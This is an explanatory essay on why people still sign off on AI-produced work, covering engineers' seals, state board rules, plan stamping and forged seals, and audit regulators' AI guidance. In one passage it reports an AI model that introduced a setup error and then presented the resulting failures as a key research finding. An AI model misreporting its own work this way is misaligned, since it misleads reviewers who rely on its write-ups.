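# Accountability, sign-off and insurance as limits on automating review

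## What sign-off means, and how to tell which limit keeps a person in review

Sign-off is a recorded act in which a named person approves a piece of work and accepts responsibility for it. Many fields require it before work can take effect. An engineer seals the drawings for a bridge, an audit partner signs the report on a company's accounts, and at a software company, changes to certain files need approval from their code owner, a designated person or team, before they join the product. People wrote most of these rules when only people could do the work, and they usually pictured a senior person reviewing a junior person's work.

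AI systems now produce much of the work in some of these fields and can check some of it, but a person usually still approves it. The reason may be that the systems make too many mistakes to work without review, or that the rules, and the liability and insurance behind them, would keep a person in review even if the systems made none. In the first case, people will leave review as the models improve, but in the second they will stay until someone changes a rule or agrees to cover the losses. In either case, a separate question is whether the person who signs still checks anything.

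### The terms in one example

Suppose an agency sells English translations of foreign contracts. Software drafts each translation, and an outside translator compares the draft with the original before it goes to the client. This is a form of review, which means checking a piece of work or a decision before it takes effect. The translator then signs off on the translation by signing a certificate that it is accurate. Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If a delivery date is wrong and nobody notices, the client can demand an explanation, and the association that licenses the translator can judge the explanation and withdraw the licence. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer punishment for it. If the client lost money because of the wrong date, the translator or the agency may have to compensate them.

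Review and sign-off usually go together, but either can happen without the other. A colleague who reads a draft as a favour reviews it without signing anything. A translator who signs without opening the original has signed off, and may well be liable, but has not reviewed the translation. That approval is a rubber stamp, meaning an approval without a check that could change the outcome. An approval is also a rubber stamp if the translator reads every line carefully but only after the agency has sent the document out.

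### Four reasons to keep the translator

The agency might keep its translator because the software makes too many errors. *The human bottleneck and accountability*, a TechTalks newsletter article, describes a similar case in which the Swedish payments company Klarna reportedly began rehiring customer-service staff after the AI agents that had replaced them fell short. Klarna brought people back because of the quality of the answers, not because anyone needs a licence to answer customers' questions about a payment.

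A law or a licence may also require a person. If a court accepts only translations certified by a licensed translator, a person must certify them however accurate the software is. More broadly, the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that such laws require a human to be present but do not ensure that the human is capable of overseeing the system.

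Someone must also bear any loss. The agency's client may want the certificate to carry the name of a person with assets or professional liability insurance, which covers claims of negligent professional work. Makers of AI coding tools also want someone else to bear the loss. As TechTalks points out, their disclaimers make the user responsible for harm from the generated code, so a company that builds on the code needs its own developer to approve it and answer for how it performs.

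Finally, the agency may have a house rule. Perhaps it lost a client years ago over a bad translation, adopted a policy of second readers, and never revisited it. No outsider would object if the agency dropped the policy. Such a rule is the easiest of the four to change, but staff who have always worked under it may mistake it for a legal requirement.

### Capability, accountability or blame

People who think that capability is the real limit expect the other reasons for human review to disappear once the errors do. The research group Epoch AI tested this directly by giving AI models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in October against the criteria they would use to judge an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that the AI could safely take over the task. They write that people will hand over more tasks as models reach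 that score on them. This had already happened with a basic chart-making task, which they dropped from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Models still fall short on the rest of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

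A score of 65% does not mean that automation saves 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues note that every October output would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Some mistakes take an expert to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up might well have believed that finding.

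Even so, the gap is closing fast. In October the two leading models had both averaged 65% on a set of tasks, of which there were eleven according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Remote Labor Index, a larger measure, shows the same trend. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rise from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3%.

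Epoch's hand-over of its charts is good evidence of what happens when errors are the only obstacle. Epoch needs no licence to publish a chart, and a clumsy one is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The case is much weaker evidence about work such as an engineer's or an auditor's, where the law may require a signature or a mistake could cause a large loss. Epoch also tested the models mainly on producing work, which doesn't show whether they can replace a reviewer. Hong's finding that the models preferred their own output to better work by people counts against it.

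The usual evidence for the claim that rules follow capability is historical. TechTalks cites elevators, which once had human operators, and the robotaxi company Waymo, which began with backup drivers and moved to remote staff as the technology improved and the regulations changed. On this account, a firm that wants to automate can either find a way to spread human oversight over more cases or wait until the system is good enough for the firm to accept responsibility for the occasional failure.

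Others hold that accountability is the limit, and that better models will tighten it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI multiplies the decisions and actions that affect people faster than institutions become able to govern them. Generating one more decision with AI costs almost nothing, but answering for it still takes attention, expertise, authority and evidence, which do not become easier to supply at the same pace. A patient with a disputed diagnosis needs someone to examine that diagnosis, even if a system produced it in a batch of ten thousand. The essay suggests imagining a hundredfold increase in a system's use and asking who would review the extra decisions, who could stop the system and who would answer to the people affected. It offers illustrations but no measurements, so it makes a stronger case that the strain on accountability exists than that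 this strain decides where people stay in review.

The most suspicious reading is that organisations keep the human mainly to absorb blame. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, of the research institute Data & Society. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology, by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over.

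Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage dwelt on the pilots' confusion. Certification rules also direct blame toward the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working properly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can officially fail. American regulations also make the pilot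 in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish writes that control has spread across the system, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

The case of a self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern. Investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not operate in autonomous mode. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, as Htin notes.

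Elish's claims were narrower than people sometimes suggest. She wrote about public perceptions of blame, chiefly in the United States, and left theories of legal liability aside. She allowed that operators may end up taking the blame by accident, and she gave a case in which they didn't take it. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, the manufacturer's software was blamed, partly because months of inquiry had come before the publicity. She also did not say that firms keep people in order to blame them. Htin comes closer to saying this, arguing that a regulator who orders people to perform oversight they cannot reliably perform is in effect ordering a breach of duty. To show that a firm keeps a person because of blame, one would need to show that it would let the person go if the blame could fall elsewhere.

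### A test for the binding constraint

That condition applies more generally. We can call a limit the binding constraint if removing it, with the others still in place, would let the human reviewer leave the process. We can test each limit in turn this way.

Sometimes more than one limit is enough by itself to keep a person in review. Suppose courts accept only certified translations and an agency's software mistranslates one contract in five. Fixing only the software or repealing only the rule would not remove the need for a translator. Arguments about automation often stall in such cases because each side can correctly say that its own limit would hold without the other. The best real-world evidence comes from places where a rule changed while the software stayed the same, or the software improved under an unchanged rule.

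Costs matter too, because a reviewer may be worth keeping even when the checking costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose no law requires the translator, the software alone makes a serious error in 2% of documents, and the translator's review lowers that to 1.5%. An error costs $1,000 and a review costs $12. The agency expects to lose $20 a document to errors without review and $15 with it. On those figures, it should stop paying for review, because it spends $12 to prevent $5 of loss.

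If signing also makes the translator bear 60% of the remaining $15 loss, the agency avoids another $9. Its total gain is then $14, which is more than the $12 fee, so it keeps the translator.

| Per document | Software alone | Reviewer, no shift of loss | Reviewer who bears 60% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from errors | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| Part of it that the signer bears | $0 | $0 | $9 |
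| Cost of the review | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| Total cost to the agency | $20 | $27 | $18 |
| Total cost to agency and signer together | $20 | $27 | $27 |

The agency saves $2 a document, but the agency and the translator together are $7 worse off than with no review. If the transfer of loss ended, the agency would drop the translator, so by the test the transfer is a binding constraint. The signature has to shift at least 47% of the remaining loss to the translator to justify the fee, and a translator who understood this would charge for taking on the risk. If the fee rose by the full $9, the agency's cost would return to $27. The arrangement survives only if the translator accepts the risk for less than $2 extra, whether because they don't understand it, have little bargaining power or can insure against it cheaply.

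Better software would also end it. The translator in the example catches a quarter of the errors. If that share holds, once the software's error rate falls below about 1.7%, the losses prevented and transferred add up to less than $12. This partly supports the capability view, because a firm has less reason to pay for someone to blame when there are fewer errors to blame them for. But the calculation treats each error as a separate event, and the result would change if losses were correlated, for example if one software fault spoiled thousands of documents at once.

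A court might apply the Learned Hand formula, which Htin uses to analyse oversight, to the same figures. Under the formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Applied crudely, this makes the agency negligent for skipping the check, since $12 is less than $20. But the check prevents only $5 of that loss, which is less than it costs, so by this comparison the agency is not negligent. A rule-maker who assumes that a human check removes most of the risk will therefore require reviews that are not worth their cost. The translator would have to catch 60% of the errors for this review to pay for itself by checking alone.

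### Why review becomes the slow step

Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review, and AI makes the writing eight times faster. The writing now takes 10 hours and the review still takes 20, so the total falls from 100 hours to 30. The project is a little over three times faster, and review has grown from a fifth of the work to two thirds. Even if the writing took no time, the 20 hours of review would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

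Few firms will use the time saved to work less. If the writers still work 80 hours, they produce eight times as much, and checking all of it at the old pace would take 160 hours. A firm that still has only 20 hours of reviewing time can let drafts pile up or give each one an eighth of the time it used to get. Stanford Law School's essay describes the second outcome in medicine, where an imaging model brings in many more cases and the clinician remains responsible for every one, but has to judge them under worse conditions.

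The total amount of review can also grow. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds, then concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch. Newer models write better, but the trial's observation that the bottleneck moves still applies. If a model learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, the scarce skill becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Similarly, when drafts are easy to produce, the scarce skill becomes judging them.

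A shortage of reviewing time is easy to confuse with a rule about who may approve work, because both leave work waiting for a person. A firm that is short of time can hire more reviewers, send them only the risky items, or have a second AI system do the first reading. If only a licensed person may approve the work, an AI first reading can shorten that person's task but cannot remove the person, and hiring helps only to the extent that licensed people are available. To tell the two limits apart, a firm can ask whether a hundred competent but unlicensed reviewers would clear the queue. If they would, the firm is short of time, but if the finished work would still need a licensed person's signature, the rule is causing the delay.

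A rule about who may approve a decision is weak because the approver can comply with it while spending very little time on the decision. According to Stanford Law School's essay, a claim-review system at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. This would satisfy such a rule, because a physician made every decision.

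### How to tell whether the signer checks anything

The time a reviewer spends on each item is the easiest measure to collect. It can rule out a check, since nobody reads a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked anything. A person can look at a screen for ten minutes and take in very little, especially when the system is nearly always right. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide past a clearly marked exit, even though they had already seen the robot malfunction.

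The rejection rate, the share of items that the reviewer sends back, is more informative but ambiguous. The translator in the cost example stops one document in 200, but so would a perfect reviewer if the software erred in only one document in 200. The detection rate, the share of real or planted errors that the reviewer catches, distinguishes the two. It is 25% for the translator and 100% for the perfect reviewer. Measuring it usually means planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, as researchers have done with people who approve coding agents' commands. Few organisations have an incentive to test their own staff this way, particularly if they value the signature more than the check.

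These figures matter little unless the reviewer has authority to refuse, meaning the power to stop the work and the information to know when to. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, the operators had the power to override the safety system. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor core, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. In other cases the reviewer has the information, but refusing is too dangerous for them. Htin describes how social workers who use predictive software in child-welfare cases are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule it and a child comes to harm, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

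## Licensed engineers' seals

State laws in the US require a licensed engineer to take charge of engineering work for the public and to seal the resulting documents. These include technical reports, calculations, drawings and specifications, according to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024). An engineer who doubts a design can refuse to seal it, which can stop the project.

### What a seal certifies

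A seal is a stamp or electronic image that identifies the engineer and indicates the engineer's role in the work. It is not a guarantee that the design is free of errors. NCEES, the national council of the state boards that license engineers and surveyors, drafts model laws for states to adopt. In its *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), it proposed defining a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". CSI treats "responsible control" as another name for responsible charge, the direct control and supervision that engineers must have exercised over work they seal.

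Only the engineer may apply the seal. Under NCEES's model law, a licence goes to an individual who has suitable education and experience, has passed the required examinations, and has five references and good character, so a computer program cannot qualify. The council's model rules have also required a digital signature to stay under its user's sole control and to become invalid if anyone changes the document. The seal ties the work to one person, as does the personal signature that some countries require of an audit partner.

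The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer in responsible charge must be active from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them, so looking over finished drawings is not enough.

Suppose a drafting company sends an engineer complete plans for a footbridge. The engineer spends two days checking every member, finds two mistakes and has them corrected. Although this is a real review, the engineer may not seal the plans under NSPE's definition, because other people chose the span, materials and foundations without the engineer's direction. An engineer who made those choices and kept discussing the design as it developed could seal the plans, even if a junior colleague had done all the calculations.

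States word the requirement differently. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to examine and direct the work continuously as it develops. New Mexico's statute, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, also refers to direction and control, but gives their purpose as ensuring that a licensee has "critically examined and evaluated" the work. That wording leaves a little more room for an engineer who comes to a design late but examines it thoroughly.

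When an AI system turns a short brief into a full set of plans, the engineer is in the same position as the footbridge reviewer. Responsible charge therefore limits how much of the design process a firm can hand over to the system, as well as determining who must approve the result.

### The boards' rules on AI

In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, may not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check AI output before using it. NCEES also urges state boards in the statement to write their own rules.

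The statement isn't law by itself. Idaho's board circulated it in January 2026 as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and told engineers in the covering letter that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. An Idaho engineer doesn't break a rule just by ignoring the statement, although the state's existing licensing rules still apply. The board also wrote that AI-generated plans and technical analyses were becoming noticeably more common nationally, and that it expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

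Florida's board relies on its existing statute. Its executive director, Raybon (2025), writes in *Regulation in the AI Era* that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work, whatever tools the engineer uses. Under the same statute, a Florida engineer must review, oversee and seal any design that an overseas team drafts for a Florida client. Raybon also asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, but leaves the question open. She concedes that the state's framework was not built for these changes.

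North Carolina's board, NCBELS, has gone furthest. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved in July 2025, tell engineers to exercise direct control over any work involving AI, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Engineers should also keep records of inputs, outputs and validation, and should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence. The guidelines are based on a binding state rule about responsible charge. NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains that an amendment removed the word "employee" from that rule but kept the ban on sealing work that the engineer did not directly control and personally supervise.

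### Output that nobody could recompute

The North Carolina requirement is that engineers be able to reproduce the output, but they need not do a fresh calculation every time. It does not mention working by hand, so an engineer could use conventional software. The guidelines separately ask engineers to validate AI outputs regularly.

The difficulty arises with designs that are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose an AI system chooses the steel sections for a floor of 40 beams, with 30 possible sections for each. No engineer could search all of the roughly 10<sup>59</sup> combinations, but an engineer can use an ordinary analysis program to check whether each beam in the proposed design is strong and stiff enough. The engineer can easily comply if "reproducing the output" means recalculating the strength of the proposed floor. But if it means arriving at the same floor independently, the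 engineer may be unable to comply, and the requirement would bar a design that any competent colleague could verify.

A prediction can be even harder to check. If a model estimates the wind pressure on an oddly shaped tower from thousands of earlier wind-tunnel tests, an engineer could commission a new test, but that would take up most of the time the model saved. For a model that predicts which of a city's pipes will break next year, there may be no independent method. On a strict reading, an engineer could not then rely on the prediction in sealed work, even if the model had been right for ten years. Better AI would not change this, because the limit depends on what the engineer can check without it.

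Engineers have long sealed work that they couldn't recompute by hand. NCEES's proposed definition of a "significant structure" mentions dynamic time-history analysis, in which a computer simulates a building's response to an earthquake in small time steps. But the profession set conditions on using computers. As NSPE recounts in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), its Board of Ethical Review considered computer-aided design about 35 years ago. The Board saw computer drafting as a mere enhancement, but wanted assurance that engineers who also used computers for design understood the technology's limits. It concluded that an engineer could ethically seal the resulting documents if the engineer, or others under the engineer's direction and control, had prepared them.

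Engineers have good reasons to trust an analysis program more than a generative model. The program solves known equations and should give the same answer to the same inputs. A colleague can run the same structural model in another program, and a quick sum shows whether the forces at the foundations match the weight of the building. A generative model's output is probabilistic and can look complete while leaving out something important. But these differences concern how easily an engineer can check the answer, and whether a person could reproduce the answer is a poor measure of that. NCEES's call for independent checks fits the problem better, because it would let an engineer use a design that nobody could have found unaided, if there were a reliable way to test it.

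### A polished report and a faulty design

NSPE's Board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-02. The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer. Engineer A's mentor used to review the drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A has observed for over a year. Engineer A uses AI for both, including a drafting tool new to the market, and does not mention using AI.

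For the report, Engineer A enters the client's information into the software, refines the prompts, checks key facts against journal articles, searches for copied phrasing and adjusts the wording. The client thinks the report reads as if two people wrote it but is otherwise satisfied. For the plans, Engineer A does only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for the site. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and a lack of safety features that local regulations require.

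The Board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and checked the draft as thoroughly as one might check an intern's work, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A uploaded the client's private information to an open tool without permission, which the Board compared to publishing it, and did not supply the necessary technical citations.

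On the plans, the Board held that using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that it was unethical to seal the tool's output without having maintained responsible charge. The errors showed that the review had been insufficient, and they could have put the public at risk. The Board said Engineer A should have set the guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged the recommendations, understood the outputs, and accepted the design only once it met the engineer's own and the profession's standards.

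Under that description, an engineer can use AI without ending up in the footbridge reviewer's position, because the engineer directs the work before there is anything to check. The Board quoted NSPE's rule that reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough, yet the main difference between the acceptable report and the unacceptable plans was how carefully Engineer A had reviewed each. It is therefore unclear whether an exhaustive check could make plans acceptable if an AI system had produced them with little direction.

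The Board was also unclear about disclosure. It first reasoned that the duty to give credit warranted telling the client about the AI because it had shaped the documents so much. It then concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, but recommended that engineers consider disclosure when AI plays a significant part.

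Case 24-02 is an ethics opinion, so it cannot show how often AI plans contain such errors or how often engineers miss them. The boards' AI rules do not require anyone to measure how often a sealing engineer catches errors. The client in Case 24-02 caught what the engineer had missed, but many clients hire an engineer because they cannot catch such errors themselves.

### Plan stamping

"Plan stamping", or sealing work that the engineer did not control, is older than AI. *A Tough Lesson*, an article from the training company PDH-Pro, describes a Kentucky case in which an engineer sealed a plan by a drafting technician who was not under his control. He had not known the project existed until someone asked him to sign off. The penalty was a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course. In November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) disciplined a Houston engineer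 for failing to confine his seal to work he had done, supervised directly or, for standard specifications, reviewed and selected.

A case in the US Virgin Islands shows how casually an engineer's seal can be used. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, an engineer let his seal appear on land surveys although he had no surveyor's licence, had taken no part in the work and had not visited the properties. A student had made the seal on a computer, misspelling the engineer's name, and the man producing the surveys had included it in his standard drawings. He testified that "everyone does it", but the board found this claim unsupported. The board also had evidence that the engineer had admitted the stamping to one of its members in 2019.

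In all these cases, the engineer lent or applied the seal, but in a recent Oklahoma case the engineer had not agreed to its use. In April 2025, a permit application for a public bathing place at an apartment complex named an engineer who had left the firm Isch & Associates in 2023. The signature did not match the one on file, the seal appeared altered, and the contact email belonged to the firm. The engineer complained to the state board in June. According to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026), the board concluded that the firm and Earnest Isch, who had no current engineering licence, had knowingly or recklessly used a fraudulent seal. The Attorney General's office approved the board's proposal to fine each of them $20,000.

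Forgery of this kind seems to be growing. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* reports a significant increase in recent years, including cases where clients had hired designers through the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork. The board traced one culprit to Bangladesh. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) calls fraudulent seals a growing issue, and its *2026 POLC Minutes* (2026) report that the council has set up a working group on them.

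An engineer whose seal has been forged can expose the forgery. Maryland's board says that misuse often comes to light when a property owner, official or inspector tries to contact the engineer named on the drawings. Contacting the engineer would not expose plan stamping, because the engineer would confirm that the seal was genuine. Digital signatures, which Maryland recommends, can prove who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer directed the work.

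There appear to be no published figures on how often boards detect plan stamping. Disciplinary lists include only cases that boards caught, and they tend to include offences that are easy to prove. The first three entries for 2019 in the Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Disciplinary Actions* concern engineers who had not met continuing-education requirements. Investigating complaints about competence takes far more work. Alabama's board relies on technical advisers to examine the documents in these complaints and limits how many reviews each adviser takes on in a year because of the time involved, according to its *2026 April BELS Newsletter* (2026).

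A board could estimate how often engineers seal designs they did not control by picking sealed projects at random and asking the engineers for evidence of their decisions. The records that North Carolina asks for would make this easier. Without such audits, a seal is good evidence of who will answer for a design but much weaker evidence that the engineer controlled it. AI could weaken the evidence of control further, since an engineer who once needed a drafting company to supply plans for stamping can now generate them alone.

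### The licence or the reliability of AI

Engineering firms seem to see their own organisation as the main obstacle to using AI well. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association for engineering companies, interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, lawyers, insurers, software vendors and licensing officials. Nearly all acknowledged that AI makes things up, but very few considered this the profession's greatest concern. They worried more about whether firms had good data, sound checking procedures and engineers with enough judgement to notice a mistake. One public client cared only whether the answer was right, not whether a firm used AI.

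Many compared AI to structural-analysis software, whose results engineers have always had to validate. Licensing officials insisted that responsible charge must not become passive oversight. The ACEC Research Institute expects AI to make fewer but subtler errors, which will take closer scrutiny to find. A public client feared that professionals would lose the expertise to find them. That loss would also undermine North Carolina's requirement, because engineers who stop doing calculations may eventually be unable to reproduce them.

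These interviews are better evidence of how the industry thinks than of what AI can do. The Institute warns against treating them as a statistical sample, and it did not measure error rates. Many interviewees also have a stake in the present system, and a firm that sells licensed engineers' judgement is unlikely to tell its trade association that clients could do without it.

Even if AI designs became perfectly reliable, the law would still require a licensed engineer in responsible charge. If the licence requirement disappeared and AI stayed as it is, many clients would probably still want an engineer for a hospital or a long bridge. A missing safety feature there could kill people, and public evidence that AI can reliably avoid such omissions is lacking. A professional liability policy that excluded AI losses would give clients another reason to keep an engineer. For that work, the licence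 requirement and the doubts about AI are each enough to keep a person in review, so neither is the binding constraint by itself.

By contrast, where one program already produces a routine load calculation reliably and a second can confirm it, the licence requirement may be the only thing that keeps an engineer involved. The requirement already limits automation in such work, and it will do so in more kinds of work as AI design improves.

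Alaska came close to testing this in the summer of 2026. Its licensing board was due to expire on July 1, and on June 18 the governor vetoed a bill to extend it. The dispute was unrelated to AI; objections to an earlier version of the bill concerned wastewater design, procurement and the recognition of interior designers. Legislators overrode the veto the next day by 45 votes to 15. NCEES's president, Elizabeth Beckett, writes in *Licensure Exchange* that the debate had turned to who would design the state's gas and other infrastructure, and who would be accountable for its safety.

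A state could let AI do more while keeping the licence. It could allow an engineer to seal an AI-generated design after a documented independent check, even if the engineer had not directed the work from the start. The engineer would remain accountable but would need to spend time only on the check. New Mexico's wording is already close to allowing this, while Alabama's would need to change.

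## Audit partners' signatures

An audit report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Investors and lenders need that opinion because they cannot check the company's records themselves. One person in the audit firm, the engagement partner, is responsible for the audit and its report, but a team does most of the work. The partner may rely on tests that supervised staff carried out and wrote up, whereas an engineer who seals a design should have directed it from the start. Replacing some staff with software therefore changes the partner's role less than it would change the engineer's.

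### From workpaper to report

Suppose a firm audits a furniture retailer. A junior auditor picks 60 sales, compares each with the order, the delivery note and the payment, and records what they did and found in a workpaper. By signing off on the workpaper, the junior attests to having done the test. A manager then reads it and might ask why two deliveries took place after the year-end. By signing off, the manager attests that the junior did the test properly and that the evidence supports the conclusion.

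The engagement partner doesn't repeat the test. Partners concentrate on the questions where a mistake would distort the accounts most, such as whether the retailer can still sell its old stock for what it paid, and on whether the workpapers together support the opinion. The partner's sign-off therefore covers a few judgements the partner made and a lot of work the partner knows mainly from other people's records.

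Finally, an engagement quality reviewer, a senior auditor from outside the team, examines the team's most important judgements and decides whether to approve the report's release. In the US, a firm may not issue an audit report without this review, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024).

The quality reviewer sees less of the underlying evidence than anyone else in the chain, so the approval depends heavily on the workpapers having been prepared honestly. The reviewer must also approve the audit report before the client uses it. JD Supra's *Common PCAOB Inspection Findings* lists firms that let clients use the report too early, reviewers who lacked the competence for the job, and files that did not show which documents the reviewer had read. These findings come from inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for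 audits of American public companies and inspects the firms that perform them.

### The British guidance on AI

In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) became the first audit regulator to issue guidance on generative and agentic AI. Agentic systems can take several steps toward a goal without instructions for each one. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime". The "or" makes the definition broad enough to include a person who sets an agent's goal and looks at its work only at chosen control points, even if the agent does most of its work unseen.

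The FRC groups the risks to audit quality under three headings. The output may be deficient, with invented, missing or distorted information, bad reasoning or contradictions. An auditor may also misuse a sound output. For instance, if a tool summarises only the lease clauses in a set of contracts, an auditor may mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts and miss other obligations. Lastly, the firm's methodology may allow a procedure that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. This could happen if a firm overrates a tool that examines every transaction but provides weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test would.

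Human review is one of several ways to guard against deficient output. The FRC also describes careful system design, testing before release, and training and rules for staff, and it lets firms rely more on some of these than on others. Less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. Reviewers need enough expertise to spot likely errors and should know about automation bias. They may also need to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's output.

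Auditors who examine a company's revenue usually test a sample of its customer contracts. In one of the FRC's worked examples, an AI tool reads all the contracts and checks for signs of risk, such as refund terms, bonuses or an unusually long duration. It also assesses harder questions, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually. A separate component gives each contract a risk score based on the answers, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. The tool refers a question to a person when its confidence in the answer is low, but the firm does not require anyone to check the classifications contract by contract. The auditor only has to consider whether the results fit what the team knows about the company, and watch for signs of tool errors during testing.

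Suppose the company has 2,000 contracts and the tool selects 70. The auditors test those 70, and nobody reads the other 1,930. A traditional sample would also leave most of the contracts unread, but now software chooses which ones the auditors look at. If it gives a low score to a contract with an oddly worded refund clause, the team will probably never see that clause. The main protection is the testing that the firm did before it released the tool.

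The FRC accepts some errors of this kind if the audit as a whole becomes safer. If 20 of the 2,000 contracts contained misstated revenue and an ordinary sample of 70 would include five of them, a tool that selected 14 of the 20 would be an improvement despite missing six. But the FRC publishes no error rates and sets no minimum standard for a tool, leaving both to the firm's professional judgement. Its examples show what a regulator would tolerate, but they are hypothetical and don't show how well any firm's tools perform.

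In the other worked example, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, but the auditor must still read them. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system could make this unnecessary. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough, and thought it more efficient to have someone read the minutes to gain the confidence it needed. Better models could therefore remove this task, as models have already removed the contract-by-contract check in the previous example.

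More reliable AI would not remove the need for a signature. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the statement that accompanied the guidance, says that "the human auditor is always accountable". Accountability rests with the firms and with "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports on a firm's behalf. This rule therefore prevents firms from automating the sign-off, while the reliability of AI determines much of how the work leading up to it is done. North Carolina's engineering board links the two by asking engineers to be able to reproduce an AI program's output. The FRC has no such test and allows firms to use a model whose training data and inner workings they cannot examine, although they may then need to test its outputs more heavily.

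The FRC acknowledges that auditors, like engineers, could lose expertise over time, but its guidance covers only risks on the audits where firms use the tools. If software prepares most workpapers, future managers and partners may be worse at the review that the guidance relies on.

### The American rules

The PCAOB has issued no comparable guidance, so its existing standards on supervision, documentation and evidence apply to work done with AI. The partner remains responsible for the audit whether a junior or a program selected the contracts.

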